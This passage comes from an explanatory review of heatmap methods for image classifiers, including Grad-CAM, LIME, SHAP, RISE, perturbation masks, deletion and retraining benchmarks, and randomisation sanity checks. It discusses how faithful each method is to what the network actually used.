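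They measured the size (norm) of the heatmap in the dead zone as a percentage of that of the whole heatmap. An evenly bright map would score about 49%, and a faithful one would score 0%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% and HiResCAM scored 0%. The network is artificial, so this doesn't show how often the error occurs in ordinary networks, but it does show that Grad-CAM can highlight regions the network didn't use.

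HiResCAM failed differently, leaving the lower 61% of the image blank even though much of that area could still affect the score. A cell's receptive field is much larger than the square it covers in the enlarged heatmap, so evidence from lower in the image can reach the score through a cell higher up. HiResCAM's values for the cells are exact, but mapping them to pixels is still guesswork, as it is for Grad-CAM.

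### Grad-CAM++ and sharper maps

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, objected instead that Grad-CAM often misses some of the objects when an image contains several of one class, or covers only part of a single object. In their example, three feature maps of 80 positions each are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, with a slope of 1 wherever a map is active. Grad-CAM averages the slopes, giving the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so whatever activates the third map almost vanishes from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive slopes, intended to make small areas count as much as large ones.

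To test Grad-CAM++, its developers multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the parts with low values, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet the average drop was 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. Thirteen people then compared heatmaps for 250 images. They chose Grad-CAM++ about twice as often as Grad-CAM, and a third of the votes were for "same". They were asked which map best described the object, so their votes measured how well the maps covered the object, not whether they showed what the network had used.

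The elaborate weighting appears to do very little. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in its derivation and showed that the formula used in practice reduces to

$$\frac{1}{2 + \text{a term that is usually small}}$$

Nearly every slope therefore gets a weight of about one half. On 10,000 images, most weights were close to that value, though a few reached hundreds of thousands when the denominator was near zero. A version of Grad-CAM that discards negative slopes, as guided backpropagation does, performed almost as well as Grad-CAM++.

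*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, August 2026) reversed the 2017 ranking. Ahmed and Syfullah trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs and compared the two methods on 200 images. The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper and stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little more. When they darkened each image according to its map, confidence fell by 97.40% with Grad-CAM++ and by 53.71% with Grad-CAM. Tests that delete or restore pixels in order of importance also favoured Grad-CAM. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network used the whole hand, so the sharper maps left out evidence. The result comes from one small network, but it is a good reason not to choose a method by how precise its maps look.

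New variants keep appearing. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026) approximates the pattern of slopes across each map instead of averaging the slopes. The paper proves that the approximation is the best of its kind, but states that this optimality does not predict how well the heatmap will locate an object. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the whole family, finds no weighting rule that is guaranteed to be faithful, gives high resolution, needs little computation and works on any model.

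### Grad-CAM in 2025 and 2026

The original Grad-CAM is still widely used. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists 31,032 citations for it and 3,748 for Grad-CAM++. Medical imaging studies use it heavily. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found it in 31 of the 47 studies that used an explanation method, but another 80 studies used none. Grad-CAM is probably popular largely because it needs only one forward pass and one partial backward pass, with no retraining.

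*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers who use Grad-CAM report which layer they chose and compare the maps with experts' annotations. It also recommends deleting the highlighted regions to see whether the output changes, and randomising the network's weights to check that the maps change. Draelos and Carin note that plain Grad-CAM has passed the randomisation check, while Guided Grad-CAM failed it.

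Many researchers now apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A transformer represents an image as a list of tokens, usually one for each small patch, so researchers must choose which layer's tokens to use and how to arrange them as a grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) audited 175 papers that did this and found that most did not fully describe how they adapted the method. Two heatmaps labelled Grad-CAM may therefore come from different calculations.

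*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested one adaptation of Grad-CAM on a small transformer by deleting the regions ranked most important first, so a lower score is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random order at 0.480. Attention rollout, which combines the transformer's measures of how much each patch draws on the others, scored 0.221. Grad-CAM also scored between 0.495 and 0.525 on the study's convolutional networks, so the mismatch with transformers that the study describes can't fully explain the poor result.

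## The husky and the snow: explaining by covering parts of the image

Layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM all need a network's internal values or its gradients. Another approach is to cover part of an image and measure how much the score falls, as in the occlusion maps used to check Grad-CAM. This requires only the network's output, so it works on any classifier.

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs to find out whether their network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings. They recorded the probability of the correct class at each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture labelled "car wheel", the most active feature map in layer 5 responded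 to the writing on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the probability most.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately planted the best-known shortcut that such a method has exposed. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on the output of an early layer of a pretrained Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

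Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted it to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions after seeing explanations that marked the parts of each photograph behind the prediction.

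| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused most of this change, but the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs again without explanations. Almost half the students had already suspected the snow, and the classifier had only one fault, an obvious one.

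### LIME

The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates the classifier with a much simpler model that only has to be right for variations of one image. It works in five steps:

1. A standard algorithm divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. The program makes many copies of the image and greys out a random selection of superpixels in each. A list *z*′ of ones and zeros records which superpixels are still visible in the copy *z*.
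3. The classifier gives each copy a score *f*(*z*).
4. Each copy gets a weight π(*z*), which is larger the closer the copy is to the original image *x*.
5. The program fits a linear model *g* to the scores, with one coefficient per superpixel. It keeps only a fixed number of superpixels, such as ten, and drops the rest.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

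where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight declines. Suppose an image has two superpixels, snow and dog, and the score for "wolf" is 0.9. It falls to 0.2 without the snow, to 0.8 without the dog and to 0.1 without both. The model *g* = 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × dog fits all four scores exactly, so the snow gets 0.7 and the dog 0.1.

The Inception network labelled a photograph of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME's explanation marked the fretboard. Each explanation of that network took about ten minutes in 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no choice of patches can explain the label, because the colour covers the whole image. A linear model may also fit badly even close to the image, though the program can report how badly. The superpixels are a further weakness,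 because the algorithm that produces them has no information about the network. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman warn in *Explaining with trees* that LIME may deviate from the network's internal logic, and they build the segments from the network itself.

### When patches work together

LIME covers several patches at once because covering them one at a time can give a wrong picture of how much each patch matters. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 if at least one of a dog's ears is visible, and 0 otherwise. Covering one ear doesn't change the score, so neither ear seems to matter. If the network instead gives a 1 only when both ears are visible, covering either one reduces the score to 0, so each ear seems to account for the whole score.

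Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product-review classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so the right explanation was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. Removing one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because losing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with such cases by considering every combination. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the patches in the set *S* are visible, and *n* the number of patches. The Shapley value of patch *i* is

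$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average rise in the score when patch *i* appears, taken over every possible order of uncovering the patches. If either ear is enough, the first ear to appear adds 1 and the second adds nothing, and if both are required, the reverse happens. Each ear comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½ in both cases.

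Lundberg and Lee (2017) built their method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on these values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They considered explanations that add up one number per feature, as LIME's linear model does, and proved that only one such explanation has a set of desirable properties. For images, programs usually have to approximate it, since 50 superpixels have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

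With two patches, LIME also gives ½ and ½ if it weights all four combinations equally. But if σ is so small that copies with both ears covered get almost no weight, the coefficients approach 0 and 0 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second, as if the program had covered one ear at a time. The proximity weights can therefore bring back the problem that the random combinations were meant to solve.

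Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they give the husky's two ears the same scores whether the network needs both ears or only one. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, that one score per feature ignores interactions between features.

### Random masks and optimised masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispensed with superpixels. Their program makes a grid of 7 × 7 cells, switches each cell on or off with equal probability, and enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image. It shifts the result by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which darkens the parts that are off. After *N* such masks $M_k$, the importance of pixel *p* in image *x* is

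$$S(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_k)\, M_k(p)$$

Apart from the effect of the masks' soft edges, a pixel's value in a RISE map is the average score over the masks that leave it visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. A pixel with no influence therefore doesn't get 0. If either ear is enough for a score of 1, each ear gets 1 and an irrelevant patch gets 0.75, so only the differences within a map are meaningful. RISE needed 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for a 50-layer ResNet, and some maps were still noisy. In a photograph of sheep that the ResNet partly took for a cow, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

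Instead of trying masks at random, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest area whose removal destroys the score. Each pixel has a mask value *m* between 1 (untouched) and 0 (fully blurred), and gradient descent minimises

$$\lambda \,\lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

Here Φ blurs the image according to the mask, $f_c$ is the score for the class, and λ is the price of blurring. They also described the reverse search, for the smallest area that preserves the score. These two searches distinguish the cases that Shapley values treat alike:

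| Method | Either ear is enough | Both ears are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cover one ear at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| RISE (irrelevant patch) | 1 and 1 (0.75) | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.25) |
| Smallest area to remove | both ears | one ear |
| Smallest area to keep | one ear | both ears |

Like activation maximisation, the search finds patterns that exploit quirks of the network. Without precautions, one mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask, a total variation penalty and small random shifts, which are similar to the remedies used for synthesised images.

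For a picture of chocolate sauce, their mask covered the spoon rather than the jar. To check this, they blurred each in turn, and the score fell more when they blurred the spoon. Spoons seemed to be more common than jars in ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce, so the network had probably learned a shortcut. In a picture of a truck, a competing heatmap highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

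### Grey squares are unfamiliar too

With all these methods, the score may fall because a photograph with a grey square or a black hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the image has lost evidence. Covering part of an image can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the network may well classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

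The difficulty also affects the tests that researchers use to rank heatmaps. Petsiuk and colleagues defined two that have become standard. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The result is the area under this curve. A probability that falls steadily from 1 to 0 gives 0.5, while one that collapses after a few per cent of the pixels gives almost 0, so lower is better. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so higher is better. Their results for the ResNet were:

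| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE scored best on both tests, but the deletion test replaces pixels with black, as RISE does, and so favours methods that rely on the same replacement. The choice of blur for insertion and black for deletion was partly practical. Blur gave every method a higher insertion score, but in the deletion test a good classifier could often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

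### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are covered is due to the network never having seen such images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on photographs damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still held most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network had failed largely because such images were new to it.

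Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore removes the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. If accuracy drops a lot, the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the image could not replace. They applied the test to 18 variants of heatmap methods on three collections of photographs. This took 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

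Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random choice of pixels, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. They did no better than a Sobel filter, which does not depend on the network. Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

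ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps, so these results may be less damning than they look. Suppose the original network recognises a dog by its left ear alone. A perfect heatmap would mark that ear, but a new network trained without it could learn to use the right ear, so accuracy would hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem, but reply that accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant pixels are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal.

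The shape of the removed area also matters. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better, and the study's own method matched it only when its maps were smoothed. A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours more easily than it can fill in a large hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports that the test persistently favours blurry maps.

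### Information in the shape of the hole

A more serious flaw is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a heatmap traces the outline of a horse, removing those pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* by training a network only on black-and-white masks of the pixels a heatmap method had selected. On CIFAR-10, it named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

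They expressed this in terms of mutual information *I*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Let *x*′ be the image after removal, *C* its class and *M* the mask:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the visible pixels add to the mask, which the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the hole. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the hole is clearly visible in the image, as it is when all removed pixels have the same colour. A random mask contains no information about the class, so this leak through the hole's shape may partly explain why random removal beat real heatmaps in ROAR.

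To make the hole hard to see, Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and added a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal neighbours has a weight of 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

This made the test more consistent. A good heatmap method should do well whether the test removes the most important or the least important pixels first. The rankings of eight methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other. The version without retraining, called ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds per method, while ROAR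 took 65 minutes.

The new filling also changed how the methods ranked. Among integrated gradients and its averaged variants, SmoothGrad came first and VarGrad last, nearly the opposite of what Hooker and colleagues had found. The two studies mainly used different photographs, so the filling may not explain the whole reversal. But Rong and colleagues also saw the order change on the same photographs when only the filling changed. ROAD has not settled the matter, because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that it also has the preference for blurry maps.

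The problem persists in current work. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heatmaps for a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as healthy, benign or malignant. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing patches, three of which replaced them with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer leave the patches out of its calculation altogether. Selected scores, where lower is better, were:

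| Order of removal | Black | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the same two methods ranked highest with every replacement, and the gaps between those two were smaller than the margin of error. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The larger effect was that black patches made every method look about as bad as a random order, while attention masking showed clear differences between them. An ordinary convolutional network has no equivalent of attention masking, because every pixel must have some value.

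### Do heatmaps help people predict a network?

None of these tests involves the people the heatmaps are meant for. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked 1,150 people recruited online to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. One group saw no heatmaps in any round, and another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, which did not depend on the classifier.

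There were three tasks. The first repeated the husky case with a similar set of photographs, half of them misclassified, so that knowing about dogs was no help. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. The third concerned kit foxes and red foxes, which a 50-layer ResNet often confused. The table gives accuracy relative to the group without heatmaps, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement:

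| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Grey square (occlusion) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round of the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. This is stronger evidence than the 2016 experiment because Colin and colleagues used separate groups and measured predictions instead of opinions. They did not test LIME, but their result for the grey square shows that covering parts of an image can help people find this shortcut. No heatmap helped with the foxes, and the finer maps did best with the leaves, perhaps because the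 relevant details, such as veins and edges, are small.

Scores on the deletion test did not predict which heatmaps would be useful to people. Some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful. The test may still measure faithfulness, since a faithful heatmap can be hard to learn from, but it is a poor guide for choosing a heatmap to show to users.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which part of the image the network used, but not which feature of that part mattered. Highlighting the background is enough to tell snow from grass, since the two look different, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network used their width or their pointed tips. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. However, they compared only three tasks, and the fox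 task differs from the other two in more than how alike the highlighted regions look.

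## The network with random weights: checks that heatmaps can fail

Deletion tests remove parts of the photograph, so a falling score may only mean that the picture has become unlike the images the network was trained on. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the photograph intact and replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. A heatmap that reflects what the network has learned should change under this test, but some popular heatmaps hardly did.

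### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the learned weights with random numbers. It starts with the layer that produces the class scores and works down towards the pixels, with a new heatmap made after each step. For Inception v3, this took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also tried randomising each layer on its own, leaving the others intact.

The second test uses a network trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues took images of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes and shuffled their labels, so that a three might be labelled a seven. They then trained a new network until its answers matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than chance. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

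To avoid judging the maps by eye alone, Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity. One was rank correlation, which depends on whether the signs of the pixel values are kept. Suppose four pixels have the values (4, −3, 2, −1) in one map and (4, 3, −2, −1) in the other. Without the signs, the two rankings are identical and the correlation is 1, but with the signs it is only 0.2. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and another measure compares the directions of the edges in each part of the map. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every measure came out within 0.002 of zero.

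### Which heatmaps changed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed drastically as soon as the top layer was random, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed even when every layer was random. For one X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a trained network and a completely random one.

That last comparison needs a correction. A reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps appeared to match the guided backpropagation maps pixel for pixel, which should not happen. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both kinds of map identical when the early layers were random. The most striking pictures therefore probably overstate the failure. But guided backpropagation also failed in Sixt and colleagues'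 own runs, where its maps stayed the same after they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. Maps that don't depend on the last layer can't explain why the network scored one class above another.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the object remained visible and the structural similarity stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to almost zero. The object remained visible because both methods end by multiplying by the image, which leaves black pixels at 0. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a digit on a black background still appears when random numbers replace the gradient. A reviewer replied that this applies mainly to digits, since photographs contain much less black, and that the real fault is giving black a special role.

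Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared integrated gradients with and without the multiplication by the input. Without it, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half as high as with it. For a classifier of film reviews, randomisation changed the maps both with and without the multiplication. They recommend that users make the same comparison on their own maps, which takes almost no extra computation.

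### Edges without training

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no training, and some looked strikingly similar to it. Because an edge detector also draws the outline of a bird, that outline in a heatmap does not alone show that the network recognised the bird, though a viewer may well take it as evidence that it did.

A convolutional layer with arbitrary weights is enough to produce edges in a gradient map. Take a single row of pixels and a filter with the weights 2 and −1, and let the network's score be the sum of the filter's outputs after ReLU:

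```
pixels             1   1   1   1   5   5   5   5
filter output      1   1   1  -3   5   5   5
after ReLU         1   1   1   0   5   5   5
slope per pixel        1   1  -1   2   1   1
```

The slopes exclude the two end pixels, which the filter covers only once. Where the brightness is even, every ReLU is active and the slope is 1. At the step in brightness, one ReLU switches off, which changes the slopes on both sides. The gradient map therefore marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter to find one.

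Two reviewers thought the comparison proved less than it seemed to. Networks process edges, so edges in a heatmap are no surprise. A network with one convolutional layer is itself close to an edge detector, and a heatmap that shows edges would be correct for it. The objection is fair, and Adebayo and colleagues concede that random networks can do useful work, such as removing noise from images. A heatmap that ignores the weights might still reveal something about the architecture, but it can't show what a particular network learned, which is what people usually want to know when they look for a shortcut.

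### Why some backward rules ignore the later layers

Guided backpropagation fails because it largely redraws the image, as Nie and colleagues had proved for a random network with one convolutional layer. They also showed that adding more random layers makes little difference to the heatmap, because the signal that reaches the first layer from above still behaves like a list of independent random numbers.

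This depends on the filters being small, because the number of filters needed for a good copy grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in each filter. A 3 × 3 colour filter has 27 values. A filter covering a whole 224 × 224 pixel colour image would have 150,528, so the network would need more than 5,000 times as many filters. The proof does not apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are not independent random numbers.

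Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for the failure of several other methods, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of numbers that are never negative. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first neuron in the layer below receives 70% of the first neuron's relevance and 40% of the second's, and its neighbour receives the rest. Starting from two different classes, the relevance develops like this:

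| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |

After ten layers the two differ by less than 0.00001. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product *C* of such tables approaches a form in which

$$C = c\,\gamma^{\top}, \qquad C v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c$$

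The result is the same pattern *c* multiplied by a single number, whatever vector *v* comes from the later layers, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes that number. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, VGG-16 produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Sixt and colleagues checked this on 200 images by sending two random vectors backwards through each network and measuring the cosine of the angle between them along the way. The cosine rose above 0.99 for most of the modified rules, including the popular α = 2, β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, the vectors converged less on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy. The vectors did not converge under the basic rule, since it amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT was the only truly modified rule that avoided convergence, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues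 kept the two apart, the vectors converged under DeepLIFT as well.

The usual practice of combining rules helped only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones, choosing a different class could shift the heatmap's emphasis from one region to another but couldn't change the details within a region. In a 50-layer ResNet, combining rules did not solve the problem. These results are a serious objection to reading fine detail in such heatmaps as evidence for one class. They do not invalidate the discovery of the copyright tag on the horse pictures, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had confirmed by editing photographs.

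Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. It is easy to blame the network for an odd explanation, and most pictures in the standard datasets show one kind of object, so nobody sees that the map for a second class would look the same. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these maps be interpreted as representing the input information a network uses, rather than as giving each pixel a score. That might explain why the maps have helped to find shortcuts despite failing the test, but they would still be unsuited to explaining a choice between two classes.

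### How much should a heatmap change?

The test assumes that a faithful heatmap must look different after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that this depends on the task. For example, images of digits on a black background differ only in and around the strokes, so any network that distinguishes them has to use that area, whether its labels are correct or shuffled. The heatmaps of two such networks could then be similar and both be right. In experiments with simple tasks they designed, they found that some of the 2018 conclusions may have come from the tasks rather than the heatmap methods. One of the original reviewers had made a related point, that the features useful for classifying an image may also be useful for memorising it.

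A network's architecture can also make heatmaps from an untrained network look like those from a trained one. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that convolutional networks tend to concentrate their heatmaps in the middle of the image, even with random weights and random inputs. The causes include the border of zeros that most networks add around an image and the growth of receptive fields from layer to layer. Vision transformers mostly lack this bias. Because photographers like to put the subject in the middle, a random network can highlight the object by accident. When the experimenters moved objects into a corner, the heatmaps of trained networks partly followed them, while those of random networks still depended mainly on the architecture.

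In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections. One is that randomising weights from the top layer down leaves much of the signal in place. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 and another an activation of 1, and the next layer multiplies each by a random weight from the same normal distribution. The first channel will still make the larger contribution about 94% of the time. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep highlighting whatever activated that channel, which limits how much the heatmap can change.

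The other objection is that the similarity measures favour noise. A method that ignored both image and network and drew fresh random dots each time would pass perfectly. The test can therefore show that a heatmap is bad but not that it is good, and Binder and colleagues reject it as a way of ranking methods. By then, researchers were already advertising that their methods passed it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents maps in which the outline of a bird vanishes as soon as any layer of VGG-19 is random, while gradient times input shows the bird throughout. The methods do differ in this respect, but the loss of the outline is not evidence that the map of the intact network was right.

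In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways. The first version averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a noisy method no longer gains an advantage. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex, or disorderly, the heatmap becomes. This avoids having to choose an order for the layers or compare two heatmaps directly. It assumes that a random network produces a more disorderly heatmap, which seems reasonable for a gradient but is not guaranteed.

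Researchers still use the original test, often with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites its shortcomings and applies it only as a complementary check. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of networks that detect crop diseases, ran it on 40 pictures of apple leaves and reported the rank correlation with the original map:

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
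| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. It warns readers to keep this in mind when they see how often SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased spots. The failure may be less serious under Binder and colleagues' argument, because the features underneath still respond to the same parts of the leaf when only the top of the network is random. SmoothGrad's correlation did fall to between 0.20 and 0.32 once earlier blocks were random too.

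### An impossibility theorem

The randomisation tests reveal faults in particular methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit for all methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two functions equal the sum of the attributions for each function.

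A network with a single input *x* is enough to see the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two functions:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both *f* and *g* are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives *x* an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a slight increase in *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*, and nobody can tell from the attribution alone which will happen. Linearity extends the problem to functions of many inputs, which can be built by adding functions like these, one for each input.

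The theorem concerns questions of this kind, such as whether the score would rise if a feature increased a little, or whether the network is sensitive to a suspected shortcut. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's answer as a statistical test with two possible outcomes. Its sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability of answering "no" when that is true, each in the worst case over all the networks considered. Then

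$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already reaches 1, and so does answering "yes" every time.

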